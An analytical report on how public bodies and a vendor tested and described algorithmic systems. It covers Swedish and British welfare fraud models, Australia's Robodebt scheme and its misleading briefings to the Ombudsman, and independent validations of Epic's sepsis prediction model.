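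2. For a group that failed, compare its share of the people selected with its share of the people correctly selected. It fails again if these differ by more than 10 percentage points.
3. For a group that failed twice, a unit of the legal department decides whether the agency can use the model anyway.

The agency wouldn't disclose its own results, so Lighthouse Reports ran the 2017 data through the first two steps. People with higher education were the only group to fail the first step, because the model selected so few of them that their share halved. Every group passed the second, and the agency could have kept using the model unchanged.

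The thresholds explain most of this. Women made up 56% of the random sample and men 44%. Neither group would have failed step one until men's share had halved to 22%, so the model could have passed with women making up 78% of the people it selected. A woman would then have been about 2.8 times as likely to be selected as a man. The actual ratio was just over 1.5, far below that limit.

Groups that are a minority of applicants can have even larger gaps and still pass. If a quarter of applicants have a foreign background and the model is 2.5 times as likely to select them as other applicants, they make up 45% of the people selected. They pass because this is only 20 points above their share of applicants and slightly less than double it.

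Step two has a different weakness because it measures differences in percentage points of the total. If a group makes up 9% of the people selected and all of those selections are wrong, its share of the correct selections is zero. The difference is 9 points, so the group passes.

Since women passed step one, the procedure would not have tested the lower precision for women. It also doesn't check combinations of characteristics, and the agency doesn't have to change anything even if a group fails both numerical steps. An agency with this procedure can truthfully say that it tests its models for equal treatment, but an outsider who doesn't know the thresholds learns almost nothing from that claim.

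### Two wrong days counted as fraud

The agency justified both the model and its secrecy by pointing to the amount of fraud. It estimated that it wrongly paid out 1.3 billion kronor (€113 million) of temporary parental benefit a year, and that 800 million kronor of this went to parents who cheated on purpose.

Nobody had established that those parents cheated on purpose. Caseworkers had checked a random sample of applications for days that the agency should not have paid, but they did not investigate intent. They found at least one such day in 20.2% of the applications. The agency then classed every application with two or more wrong days as fraud. Lighthouse Reports calculated that this rule counts nearly a quarter of the applications with mistakes as fraud. With a threshold of four days, the share would be just over 6%. That change alone would reduce the fraud rate among all applications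 from about 5% to a little over 1%.

A four-day cut-off is no better as a test of intent, since a parent can cheat on a single day or make an honest mistake about four. The comparison shows how much the estimate depends on the cut-off. The agency refused to explain its choice, saying that doing so would "make it easier for those who want to commit fraud."

Lighthouse Reports also argued from court records that deliberate fraud is much rarer than the agency says. In 2022 the agency investigated 5,520 suspected cases and referred 1,686 to the police. The next year prosecutors reported outcomes in 1,054 cases, including 166 convictions and 83 plea bargains. These figures are weak evidence about how common fraud is, because intent is hard to prove and a prosecutor may drop a case for other reasons. The agency's estimate could be too high or too low, and its method provides no way to determine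 which.

### The replies, the inquiry and the withdrawal

The agency did not dispute the journalists' results or the design of their analysis. It mainly replied that being selected for investigation does a person no harm, because a human investigator always makes the final decision. Anders Viseth, who oversaw the algorithm, made the same argument. Lighthouse Reports answered that the agency holds back payments during investigations, and spoke to parents who had been left without money for basic needs. It is also hard to see why the agency needed an equal-treatment procedure if selection does no harm. When asked, the agency said only that having one was "appropriate."

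The agency also argued that its models find more mistakes than random checks do, and that banks, insurers and shops select people for checks by risk too. The first argument is plausible but irrelevant to whether the model treated women fairly. Viseth said "I don't think we need to be" when asked whether the agency should be more open.

In November 2024 the agency told Computer Weekly that the system "operates in full compliance with Swedish law." The agency's data protection officer had questioned the system's legality in a 2020 note. Sweden's data protection authority, IMY, opened an inquiry on 19 June 2025. In its opening letter, *Tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025), IMY cited the Lighthouse Reports article and asked which personal data the agency processed, how any AI system worked and whether the agency had assessed the risks to privacy.

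The agency replied on 5 September that it had stopped using the model just over a month earlier and had no current plans to bring it back. IMY closed the case on 18 November, explaining in *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025) that the processing it had meant to examine had stopped. It did not decide whether the model had been lawful.

The agency withdrew the model after the inquiry began, but told Computer Weekly that it did so to assess whether the model complied with the European Union's AI Act. It also said it now received absence data from employers, which it expected to be fairly accurate. Checking claims against this data may work better than scoring parents, since an employer's records show whether a parent was off work.

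The Swedish National Audit Office (Riksrevisionen, 2026) examined seven state bodies, including the Social Insurance Agency, and found that the state does not work effectively against ethnic discrimination in decisions about individuals. The weakest part was preventive work to identify the risks. The Swedish government (Regeringen) agreed that these weaknesses create a real risk that discrimination goes undetected.

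### Britain's "no immediate concerns"

Universal Credit is Britain's main benefit for people of working age. New claimants can ask for an advance while they wait for their first payment. *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) recounts that in 2020 the National Audit Office reported about 100,000 suspected fraudulent advance claims over 18 months, worth £98 million to £147 million. In 2021 the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) introduced a machine learning model as one of several countermeasures (Trendall, 2026). The model estimates the probability that a request is fraudulent and sends the riskiest requests to an employee, who approves or declines them.

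Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, which scrutinises government spending, concluded that DWP had "not yet done enough to understand the impact of machine learning." DWP responded by promising to publish an analysis of bias, according to Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee*. In its next annual report, in July 2024, DWP wrote a single sentence on the results, stating that the fairness analysis of the advances model did "not present any immediate concerns of discrimination," unfair treatment or harm to customers. DWP did not publish the analysis because it feared fraudsters would learn how the model works, according to Public Law Project's *DWP's annual report leaves many questions about AI and automation unanswered*.

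Public Law Project, a legal charity, later obtained an 11-page analysis from February 2024 under freedom-of-information law. Computer Weekly's *DWP 'fairness analysis' reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* quotes the analysis's central finding, a statistically significant disparity in referrals and outcomes "for all the protected characteristics analysed." Protected characteristics are traits covered by British equality law, and the analysis listed age, disability, marital status and nationality.

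The annual report's statement accurately gave the department's conclusion, because the department also said in its February analysis that the disparities raised no immediate concerns. (The department planned to repeat the analysis every quarter, so the annual report may have drawn on a later one.) But members of the public who read the statement would not have guessed that the department had found a disparity in every characteristic it checked. The FTC's standard would cover such an omission in an advertisement.

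The released version didn't give the size of the disparities, so it doesn't show how serious the omission was. With enough records, even a trivial difference is statistically significant. DWP had also redacted which age groups and nationalities the model referred more often, and it was unclear whether disabled people were more or less likely to be wrongly referred.

DWP was confident mainly because a human made the final decision. It had not analysed race, sex, sexual orientation or religion, but it reported no immediate concerns about these either, because the same safeguards applied to everyone. Critics objected that DWP had not discussed automation bias, people's tendency to accept a computer's output, in its analysis. DWP later gave a decent answer. The employee who handles a referral doesn't see a risk score or know that the model made the referral, and also receives some randomly chosen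 requests.

### The figures DWP published in 2025

In July 2025 DWP published a longer fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), covering April 2024 to March 2025. It gave two ratios comparing each group with a comparison group. The first compares how often the model referred their requests. The second compares how often those referrals were correct, counting a referral as correct if an employee declined the advance.

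| Group | Comparison group | Referral | Correct referral |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| Reported an illness | No reported illness | 0.37 | 0.55 |

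The figure of 49 is for people aged 66 and over, who made up 0.1% of the data and can get Universal Credit only in unusual circumstances. The results for people aged 55 to 65 are a better reason for concern. The model referred their requests 2.8 times as often as those of people aged 35 to 44, and the referrals were correct little more than half as often. Non-UK nationals were 2.27 times as likely to be referred as UK nationals. Referrals were about equally reliable for the two groups, so the model also wrongly referred non-UK nationals at more than twice the rate.

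DWP acknowledged that for some age groups the model "is not working as effectively as we would expect" and promised to retrain it to reduce the differences by age and nationality. It still concluded that there were "minimal concerns" of discrimination and kept using the model.

Like the Swedish agency, DWP had designed its own test. A result passes when the two ratios are "consistent," which in practice means that they move in the same direction. Couples passed because both of their ratios are below 1. But a referral of a couple was correct only about a quarter as often as a referral of a single claimant, which suggests that the model was referring far too many couples. This is one of the largest differences in precision in the table. Nationality failed even though its difference in precision is one of the smallest, and Northpointe had put forward equal precision as proof that COMPAS was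 fair.

The published assessment also covers less than the earlier one seemed to. DWP now said that age was the only protected characteristic it had measured, and that couple status and reported illness could not serve as proxies for marriage and disability. Too few of the people the model referred had answered the optional equality questions, so DWP had no results for race or sex. According to Trendall, Amnesty International told the Public Accounts Committee that DWP may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination."

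Some independent evidence supports the department. The Independent Monitoring Authority, which protects the rights of European citizens in Britain after Brexit, looked into the model because of concerns about nationality. DWP showed the authority's staff classified material, partly during a site visit. IMA's *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) reports that the authority was satisfied that neither nationality nor anything similar is a risk factor in the model, and it took no further action. Nobody else can check this assurance, which covers only the model's inputs. It is compatible with the ratio of 2.27, because a model can produce such a gap from other facts about a claim that differ between UK and non-UK nationals.

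A wrong referral also seems to do less harm in Britain than in Sweden. When an employee approved an advance that the model had referred, the median delay was one day. This figure leaves out people whose legitimate requests employees wrongly declined.

### What "three times more effective" means

DWP often says that the model is about three times more effective than a random check. The exact figure is 2.9, which is the share of referred requests that employees found fraudulent divided by the share in a control sample. The department says the control sample combines high-risk and low-risk requests "in equal proportions." Presumably this means that DWP sampled the same fraction of each group, which would make the comparison fair. It can't mean that half the sample was high-risk, because the sample's fraud rate would then be at least half that of the referred group, and the ratio could not exceed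 2.

Even with that figure, most referrals could be wrong. If 5% of requests were fraudulent, a model 2.9 times better than chance would have a precision of 14.5%. DWP has not published the model's precision.

The department's most senior official, Sir Peter Schofield, told the Public Accounts Committee in a letter in December 2025 that the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years, by identifying about 7,000 requests that staff then rejected. In the same letter, Schofield (2025), in *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, wrote that DWP had no "formal random enquiry programme" to measure the exact proportion of fraudulent requests. Yet DWP could not have calculated the figure of 2.9 without finding the proportion of fraud in some random sample. The letter and the figure can both be correct if that sample was informal, too small, or missed requests that other controls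 had already stopped. But MPs had asked about fraud in advances, and an approximate figure with caveats would have been more informative than the letter.

### The answer of 22 October 2026

On 9 October 2026 Ben Spencer, a Conservative MP, asked DWP how many claims AI or machine learning models had referred for investigation in each year since 2023. He also wanted to know what share of those referrals had been upheld, and how both figures differed between groups protected by equality law. Lilian Greenwood answered for the government on 22 October that the department does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation." The rest of her answer, recorded in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), was about staffing, savings and new powers. She gave none of the figures Spencer requested and did not mention the advances model.

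Greenwood's sentence is probably true, but only because it is narrower than the question. Spencer asked about referral "for investigation," and Greenwood answered about direct referral for *fraud* investigation. The advances model scores requests for an advance, which DWP treats separately from the underlying Universal Credit claim, and sends them to an employee for review before payment. DWP can therefore say that this review is not a fraud investigation and that any later investigation would be the employee's decision.

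DWP describes the same system differently in its public record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, where it gives the purpose as "fraud prevention" and says the model "sends referrals in real time to a human decision maker." The department had also published some of the figures Spencer wanted, the relative referral and outcome rates by age, 15 months earlier. If Greenwood thought his wording did not cover advances, she could have said so and pointed him to those figures.

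The department had done almost exactly that in 2025. Parallel Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* records that when another parliamentary question used the phrase "algorithmic fraud detection tool," DWP replied that it did not use that term, but named the advances model as the only machine learning model "deployed at scale in live service" and linked to the fairness assessment. That answer was also carefully worded, since "at scale" leaves room for pilots, but it disclosed the model, which an MP who read only Greenwood's answer would reasonably have concluded did not exist.

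Four weeks later, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that the department was testing an AI model to choose which claims should get a Targeted Case Review. DWP said staff would make all the decisions. According to Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review*, these reviews check whether someone is receiving the right amount. A claim at risk of being incorrect may involve fraud, but the person may also be getting too little.

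On its face this doesn't contradict the October answer. A check on the amount is not a fraud investigation, and a department testing a model might say it does not yet use it. A test that started after 22 October also could not have made the answer untrue on that day. If the test was already running, the answer is still defensible because it said "directly", and a reviewer, not the model, would pass on a case of suspected fraud.

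The answer is harder to defend because Greenwood herself listed the extension of Targeted Case Reviews among the department's activities against fraud, error and debt. The department thus counted these reviews as anti-fraud work when it described its achievements, but its denial about AI in the same answer would not cover a model that selected people for them. The October answer was narrowly worded and, on the public evidence, not false. It misled more clearly about the advances model, which had been running for five years, than about the test. Spencer might have learned more by asking whether any model, including one on trial, influences which claims or payment requests staff look at.

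## Robodebt: what Australian officials told the watchdog

Robodebt was an Australian government scheme that billed people for supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. Unlike the Swedish and British models, it used no machine learning. It applied a fixed rule, called income averaging, and anyone who knew the rule could show on paper that it gave wrong answers. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, concluded that averaging as the government used it was inaccurate and unlawful. Holmes could compel documents and testimony, so there is good evidence of what Australian officials knew when they described the scheme to a watchdog. The British case lacks such evidence.

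### The averaging rule

Australian benefits depend on a person's income in each fortnight, which recipients report themselves. Tax records show pay for the whole year. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how the Department of Human Services (DHS), which paid the benefits, spread that annual pay evenly over the year's 26 fortnights and compared the average with what the person had reported. If the average was higher, DHS invited the person to prove the average wrong. If the person did not, DHS treated the difference as undeclared income and demanded money back.

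Suppose someone earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses the job, and earns nothing in the other half. They claim benefits only while out of work and truthfully report no income. Their annual pay is $26,000, so the rule assigns them $1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 in which they earned nothing. To put a figure on the bill, assume that the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $100 a fortnight:

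$$\frac{13\times 2{,}000}{26}=1{,}000 \qquad\qquad 13\times 0.5\times(1{,}000-100)=5{,}850$$

This person owes nothing but gets a bill for $5,850. They can avoid paying it by producing payslips, though the scheme went back to 2010–11 and many people no longer had payslips that old.

The rule is reliable only for people who earn the same amount every fortnight, and people often claim benefits because their pay has stopped or varies. DHS had evidence of the problem before the scheme started. The Attorney-General’s Department's *Summary of the report*, a guide to Holmes's findings, recounts a 2014 analysis in which just over 95% of the debts that DHS calculated by averaging differed from the manually calculated amount. (The summary doesn't give the size of the differences, and some may have been small.)

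Averaging was sometimes lawful, and DHS had occasionally used it before Robodebt, usually with the recipient's agreement and other evidence of steady pay. Officials later defended it as a "last resort" for people who supplied no better information. But about 60% of people in a 2015 pilot did not respond to DHS at all, so averaging was going to be common. Between 2017–18 and 2019–20, DHS used it in roughly 52% to 66% of the debts it calculated.

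DHS also answered critics by saying that about 80% of the first letters it sent in the second half of 2016 had ended in a debt. Critics called the other 20% an error rate, which DHS denied. Both figures were of little use as measures of accuracy, because DHS had calculated some of those debts by averaging, and a debt calculated that way isn't evidence that averaging was correct.

### How averaging left the proposal

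A second department, Social Services (DSS), was responsible for benefits law. In late 2014 its lawyers advised, cautiously, that a debt based on averaged annual income "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework." But in January 2015 a colleague explained the problem to Serena Wilson, a DSS deputy secretary, in terms she later agreed were "unequivocal." DSS held that the proposal needed new legislation.

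Mark Withnell, the DHS manager in charge of the proposal, then removed every reference to averaging and to new legislation from a draft brief for the social services minister, Scott Morrison. The final brief still said that the law would have to change, and Morrison signed it on 20 February 2015. The paper that went to a Cabinet committee a month later did not mention averaging and stated that there would be "no change to how income is assessed or overpayments calculated." The committee approved it on 25 March.

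Averaging was too important to leave out of even a short paper. Holmes found that the brief to Morrison had linked it to 866,857 planned checks and savings of about $1 billion.

Holmes concluded that Withnell had set out to mislead Cabinet, and that Kathryn Campbell, the head of DHS, had known the paper was misleading and stayed silent. Campbell accepted that the paper was apt to mislead but called her failure to correct it an "oversight." Holmes also found that Morrison had "allowed Cabinet to be misled" by not asking why legislation was no longer needed. Morrison said DHS had told him that averaging was an established practice, which Holmes rejected as untrue. According to The New Daily (2023), Morrison called the findings against him "wrong, unsubstantiated and contradicted by clear documentary evidence."

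### What the Ombudsman received

Complaints rose sharply in late 2016, and in January 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates federal agencies, opened an inquiry. The inquiry was an unusually good chance to stop the scheme. AUSPUBLAW's *Beyond ‘quiet criticism’* (2023) points out that the Ombudsman could start on his own initiative, while the courts had to wait for somebody to bring a dispute.

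DHS briefed the Ombudsman's staff on 6 January. According to their notes, DHS said that its method for raising debts had not changed and that averaging was not new. On 15 January a DSS manager, Emma-Kate McGuirk, sent colleagues the 2014 legal advice as background. The next day she, Wilson and another senior official, Catherine Halbert, met the Ombudsman's staff, and none of the three disclosed the advice.

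McGuirk also telephoned Anne Pulford, a DSS lawyer who had worked on the 2014 advice. Pulford later testified that McGuirk had conveyed that the department needed some legal justification. McGuirk asked in writing whether averaging was lawful as a "last resort." On 24 January Pulford answered yes, adding that she was advising in general terms, without details of the information source or the period.

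Holmes found this answer wrong. An annual average isn't evidence of what a person earned in a particular fortnight, even if they fail to send payslips. McGuirk's lawyers said she had been genuinely uncertain about the law. Holmes didn't accept that, but made no finding that McGuirk had dictated the answer. Pulford told the National Anti-Corruption Commission that she could not recall whether they had discussed Robodebt or only DHS's older, more limited practice.

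On 19 February the Ombudsman's office asked DSS for its legal advice on averaging. DSS staff drafted a reply with both the 2014 and the 2017 advice attached, but DSS sent only the 2017 advice. Wilson testified that she couldn't remember who had decided to leave out the 2014 advice and that it might have been her or Halbert. Holmes concluded that it was Wilson.

The omission was nearly exposed because DHS had separately given the Ombudsman the brief that Morrison signed, which referred to new legislation. The Ombudsman's office asked DSS about it on 24 February. DSS answered on 1 March and this time enclosed the 2014 advice. It said DHS had since taken its concerns into account and "made adjustments to the process," so the old advice was about a different proposal. Holmes called the claim about adjustments "plainly false." DSS had withheld the instructions its lawyers received in 2014, which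 would have shown that they were advising on essentially the same scheme.

The Ombudsman therefore had the most important document five weeks before he published, but he lacked the evidence that DSS's explanation of it was untrue. Government News quotes Holmes's finding that the conduct of Wilson, Halbert and a third DSS official, Russell de Burgh, "was designed to, and did, mislead the Ombudsman."

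DHS also held back material. Its chief counsel, Annette Musolino, knew of two pieces of internal advice that fell within the Ombudsman's request and took no steps to have DHS hand them over. Holmes also found that Campbell had stopped staff from answering an internal request for legal advice on averaging because she was concerned the answer might reach the Ombudsman. The Commonwealth Ombudsman said in *Ombudsman gives evidence at Robodebt Royal Commission* (2023) that DHS officials had not engaged with the office in good faith.

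DHS meanwhile tried to shape the wording of the report. When the Ombudsman's staff sent an outline for comment, a DHS manager told colleagues they had an opportunity "to effectively co-write the report," because the office was short of time and could copy and paste DHS's suggestions. Jonathan Hutson, a senior colleague, wanted to "take out problem areas," particularly the sections on accuracy and fairness. Agencies routinely comment on drafts, and Hutson believed the outline relied on incorrect press reports. But DHS was not being candid, so the Ombudsman could not safely rely on its corrections.

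### How the 2017 report became a defence

The appendix to the Ombudsman's April 2017 report included a letter in which Finn Pratt, the head of DSS, gave an assurance that the scheme was "operating in line with legislative requirements." Pratt did not know about the 2014 advice and had taken no steps to check. The Ombudsman still gave his assurance substantial weight.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission writes that the Ombudsman found the scheme consistent with the law, but Holmes read the Ombudsman's report as avoiding the question. Her reading is more convincing. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's footnote cites page 41 of a copy that included the letters, so it may have mistaken Pratt's assurance for the Ombudsman's own finding.

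Both departments cited the report, including Pratt's statement, to defend the scheme. When Michael Keenan became human services minister in December 2017, DHS told him that the legal basis was "sound" and that the Ombudsman had endorsed the scheme's capacity to calculate debts accurately. Keenan said he had relied on the report. Holmes thought a close reading would have shown him that the report did not support what DHS had told him.

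The Ombudsman's office shares the blame. It had a signed brief saying that the law needed to change and two conflicting legal advices, yet the acting Ombudsman, Richard Glenn, did not get outside legal advice. According to the Canberra Times, Holmes concluded that Glenn's report gave the scheme "a veneer of legitimacy" through its silence and lack of clarity.

Groves (2025) notes that Holmes heavily criticised both of the office's inquiries. During the second, in 2019, new Ombudsman Michael Manthorpe drafted a section on legality. Renée Leon, who had succeeded Campbell at DHS, told him that the legal position was "not uncertain" and that commenting on it might prejudice a pending court case. Manthorpe removed the section. Two weeks later, the government's lawyers advised in a draft that the woman suing had good prospects of success. Leon received this advice before the report came out but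 did not correct what she had told Manthorpe. Holmes found her statement misleading.

### Tribunals and the Federal Court

The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed individual benefit decisions, had been overturning debts based on averaged income since 2016. On 8 March 2017, while the Ombudsman was finishing his first report, it held that averaging was unlawful because it gave too little evidence of a debt. DHS did not appeal, but it kept averaging other people's incomes. Its manager of appeals later accepted that not appealing amounted to admitting the decision was correct.

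After a critical decision by tribunal member Terry Carney, Leon asked Musolino, "Did we make an error?" Musolino said no. In August 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz sent DSS draft advice on averaging. DSS paid for the advice but never had it finalised.

In February 2019 a woman named Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court, and within days DHS recalculated it. Deanna Amato brought a second case in June. The government tried to avoid a ruling on averaging in both cases, but to defend itself it had to ask its lawyers whether averaging was legal. On 24 September the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, advised that the averaging process did not comply with social security law. Another adviser wrote in October that the government had no "properly arguable defence" against Amato.

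On 19 November 2019 the minister, Stuart Robert, announced that the government would stop raising debts solely from averaged income. The government conceded Amato's case later that month, so no judge decided whether such debts were lawful after a contested hearing. Robert had earlier publicly defended the scheme with accuracy figures that, according to Holmes, he knew could not be right. He said Cabinet solidarity obliged ministers to defend government programs, but Holmes answered that nothing obliges a minister to make false statements of fact.

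### What compelled evidence added

By then outsiders could show that averaging was unreliable and probably unlawful, but not who had known this or when. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which sat from 2022 to 2023, issued 180 notices to produce documents and 200 to give information. The government handed over more than 958,000 documents, and 115 witnesses testified.

The documents were probably more useful than the testimony, because so many witnesses couldn't remember the important decisions. For example, who had withheld the 2014 advice could not be determined from Wilson's recollection, but the emails include both the draft with the advice attached and the reply that left it out.

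Holmes recommended that the government make the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions available to independent experts, and that public servants have a legal duty to assist the Ombudsman. Independent experts would have quickly spotted the flaw in averaging. The duty to assist is meant to stop officials from concealing information from the Ombudsman, which publishing an algorithm would not do.

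### Repayments and later findings

Between 2016 and 2019 the scheme recovered more than $750 million from almost 400,000 people, according to Canberra Daily. In 2020 the government reduced to zero every debt based wholly or partly on averaging, and settled a class action. The settlement, which the Federal Court approved in 2021, added $112 million in compensation to the refunds. The claimants' lawyers later went back to court with evidence from the Royal Commission, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further $475 million. Holmes heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide after being caught up in the scheme, and was confident that there had been other such deaths.

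In September 2024 the public service commissioner, Gordon de Brouwer, found that Campbell had breached her duties 12 times and Leon 13 times. The New Daily (2024) quotes his finding that Campbell had restarted averaging in August 2017 when she "knew, or ought to have known" that the resulting debts might be inaccurate.

Holmes had also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission in a sealed chapter. The commission at first declined to investigate, but reconsidered after its inspector found that the commission's head had mishandled a conflict of interest. In its March 2026 report, the commission found that Withnell and Wilson had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, Withnell by intentionally misleading DSS officials in 2015 and Wilson by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman in 2017. It cleared Campbell, Halbert, Musolino and Morrison of corrupt conduct. Clearing Halbert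 seems at odds with Holmes's finding that she had knowingly misled the Ombudsman, although misleading a watchdog and corruption are separate legal questions.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors. It did not have enough admissible evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt, because a criminal court could not hear key admissions that witnesses had made during its investigation.

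## The Epic sepsis model: vendor accuracy tested in hospitals

American hospitals could use records they already held to check the accuracy that Epic Systems claimed for its sepsis model, whereas Australia needed a royal commission to establish what officials had known about Robodebt.

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to an infection in which the patient's organs begin to fail. It causes an estimated 1.7 million adult hospital stays a year in the United States, and studies link each hour of delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026). Early signs such as fever and a fast heart rate can resemble those of other conditions, so hospitals want a warning before the diagnosis is obvious.

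Epic supplies software to 56% of US hospitals and health systems, according to University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Its medical-records software includes a sepsis model, first released in 2018. The first version was a logistic regression that calculated a score from 0 to 100 from each patient's record every 15 to 20 minutes. Each hospital chose the score at which staff would get an alert, and Epic suggested a cut-off between 5 and 8. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 in its documents, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. AUC is the chance that a random patient with sepsis scores higher than a random patient without it.

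### The test at Michigan Medicine

In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, published what they described as the first independent validation of the model. They examined 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. A stay counted as sepsis if it met a surveillance definition from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, or if it had a diagnosis code plus two signs of inflammation and one of organ failure within six hours. By this standard, 2,552 stays (7%) involved sepsis.

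The AUC was 0.63. At a cut-off of 6, the model would have sent alerts for 18% of all stays and still missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67%. Only 12% of the alerts were for patients who went on to develop sepsis, so staff who responded only to each patient's first alert would have evaluated about eight patients to find one case. If they re-examined a patient every time the score crossed 6, looking for sepsis in the next four hours, they would have needed 109 evaluations per case, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

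The model flagged about 21% of the sepsis patients whom doctors were slow to treat. That is poor, but it is three times the figure suggested by the researchers' statement, quoted in Fierce Healthcare, that the model "identifies only 7% of patients with sepsis who were missed by a clinician." The 7% is 183 patients out of all 2,552 with sepsis, including those whom doctors treated promptly. Healthcare Innovation reports that 60% of the 1,709 patients whom the model missed got timely antibiotics anyway, which leaves about 680 who did not. Adding the 183 whom the model flagged gives a total of roughly 870 patients whom doctors were slow to treat.

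### Three reasons for the gap

Singh told University of Michigan IHPI that the two sides disagreed about what counts as sepsis and when it begins. He did not say Epic's analysis was wrong. Epic had used cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, although hospitals bill inconsistently, and had set the onset at the moment a clinician intervened. A model built on these data learns to identify patients whose sepsis doctors have already recognised.

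The choice of sepsis definition can change the AUC. Dutta and colleagues tested a newer version of the model on one set of patients and got an AUC of 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions they used. They also cite a 2023 study by Cull and colleagues, which used diagnosis codes and found an AUC of 0.83 for the original model, at the top of Epic's range.

The original model's accuracy also varied between hospitals. University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports a study of nine hospitals in which the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) found that the original model's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across four health systems, all using the same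 definition of sepsis. Some hospitals could therefore reach the accuracy Epic reported, but a buyer could not know in advance whether it would be one of them.

The remaining reason is timing. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders blood cultures, a lactate test or antibiotics, and these orders go into the record that the model uses. The original model used antibiotics as an input, so its score could rise because a doctor already suspected sepsis, a problem that researchers call label leakage. The score then looks accurate in a retrospective test but gives the doctor no new information.

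### One patient's timeline

Here is an invented patient, with the score at a few moments during the day:

| Time | Event | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8:00 | The patient arrives with a cough and a fever | 2 |
| 10:00 | A nurse records a faster heart rate | 4 |
| 10:15 | A doctor suspects sepsis and orders a blood culture and antibiotics | – |
| 11:00 | The model reads a record that now includes the orders | 9 |
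| 13:00 | Blood pressure falls, and the patient meets the definition of sepsis | – |
| 15:00 | The patient is in intensive care | 30 |

Researchers usually summarise a stay by its highest score. Suppose ten other patients never develop sepsis, and their highest scores are 1, 2, 3, 3, 5, 5, 6, 8, 12 and 20. With only one sepsis patient, the AUC is the share of these ten whose highest score is lower than that patient's.

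If scores from the whole stay count, the patient's highest is 30, which exceeds all ten, so the AUC is 1.0. If only scores before 13:00 count, the highest is 9, which exceeds eight of the ten, so the AUC is 0.8. If only scores before the doctor's orders at 10:15 count, the highest is 4, which exceeds only four of the ten, so the AUC is 0.4, worse than chance.

With a cut-off of 6, the alert comes at 11:00. A test that counts any alert before the patient meets the definition of sepsis would record this as a success, two hours early, even though the doctor had ordered antibiotics 45 minutes before the alert.

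### How much the late scores mattered

The 2021 study excluded scores from after patients met the definition of sepsis, but included scores from after doctors began to act. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) excluded both in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. They used 77,582 stays at Michigan Medicine, 3,766 (4.9%) with sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, a clinician had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the definition.

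| Scores counted | AUC | Sepsis cases caught | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the definition | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first relevant order as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, the precision is about the same as the base rate, so a doctor who had not yet suspected sepsis would have done about as well by picking patients at random.

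Leakage probably does not explain the whole drop in AUC from 0.62 to 0.47. Less information is also available earlier in a stay. To check for this effect, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that excluded doctors' orders and used only vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. If the shortage of data affected both models equally, it accounts for 0.09 of the Epic model's 0.15 drop, leaving about 0.06 for leakage. Either way, the Epic model gave no useful warning before doctors acted.

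Studies elsewhere also found late alerts. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) tested the original version in two county emergency departments in Texas. The model caught 14.7% of sepsis cases, with a median warning time of zero minutes. A 2023 study found that the model seemed to predict sepsis long after clinicians had recognised and acted on it, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's sepsis model less timely, study finds*.

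### Epic's reply

Epic disputed the 2021 findings, objecting that the researchers had used a "hypothetical configuration" with a low cut-off (Jercich, *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*). Epic said a low cut-off would suit a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, but ward doctors and nurses would need a higher one.

The cut-off of 6 was within Epic's suggested range, and Michigan Medicine's operations committee had chosen it for the hospital's own alerts. A higher cut-off would have produced fewer false alarms but missed more than 67% of cases. The AUC doesn't depend on the cut-off, so the choice of cut-off can't explain why Michigan found 0.63 instead of at least 0.76.

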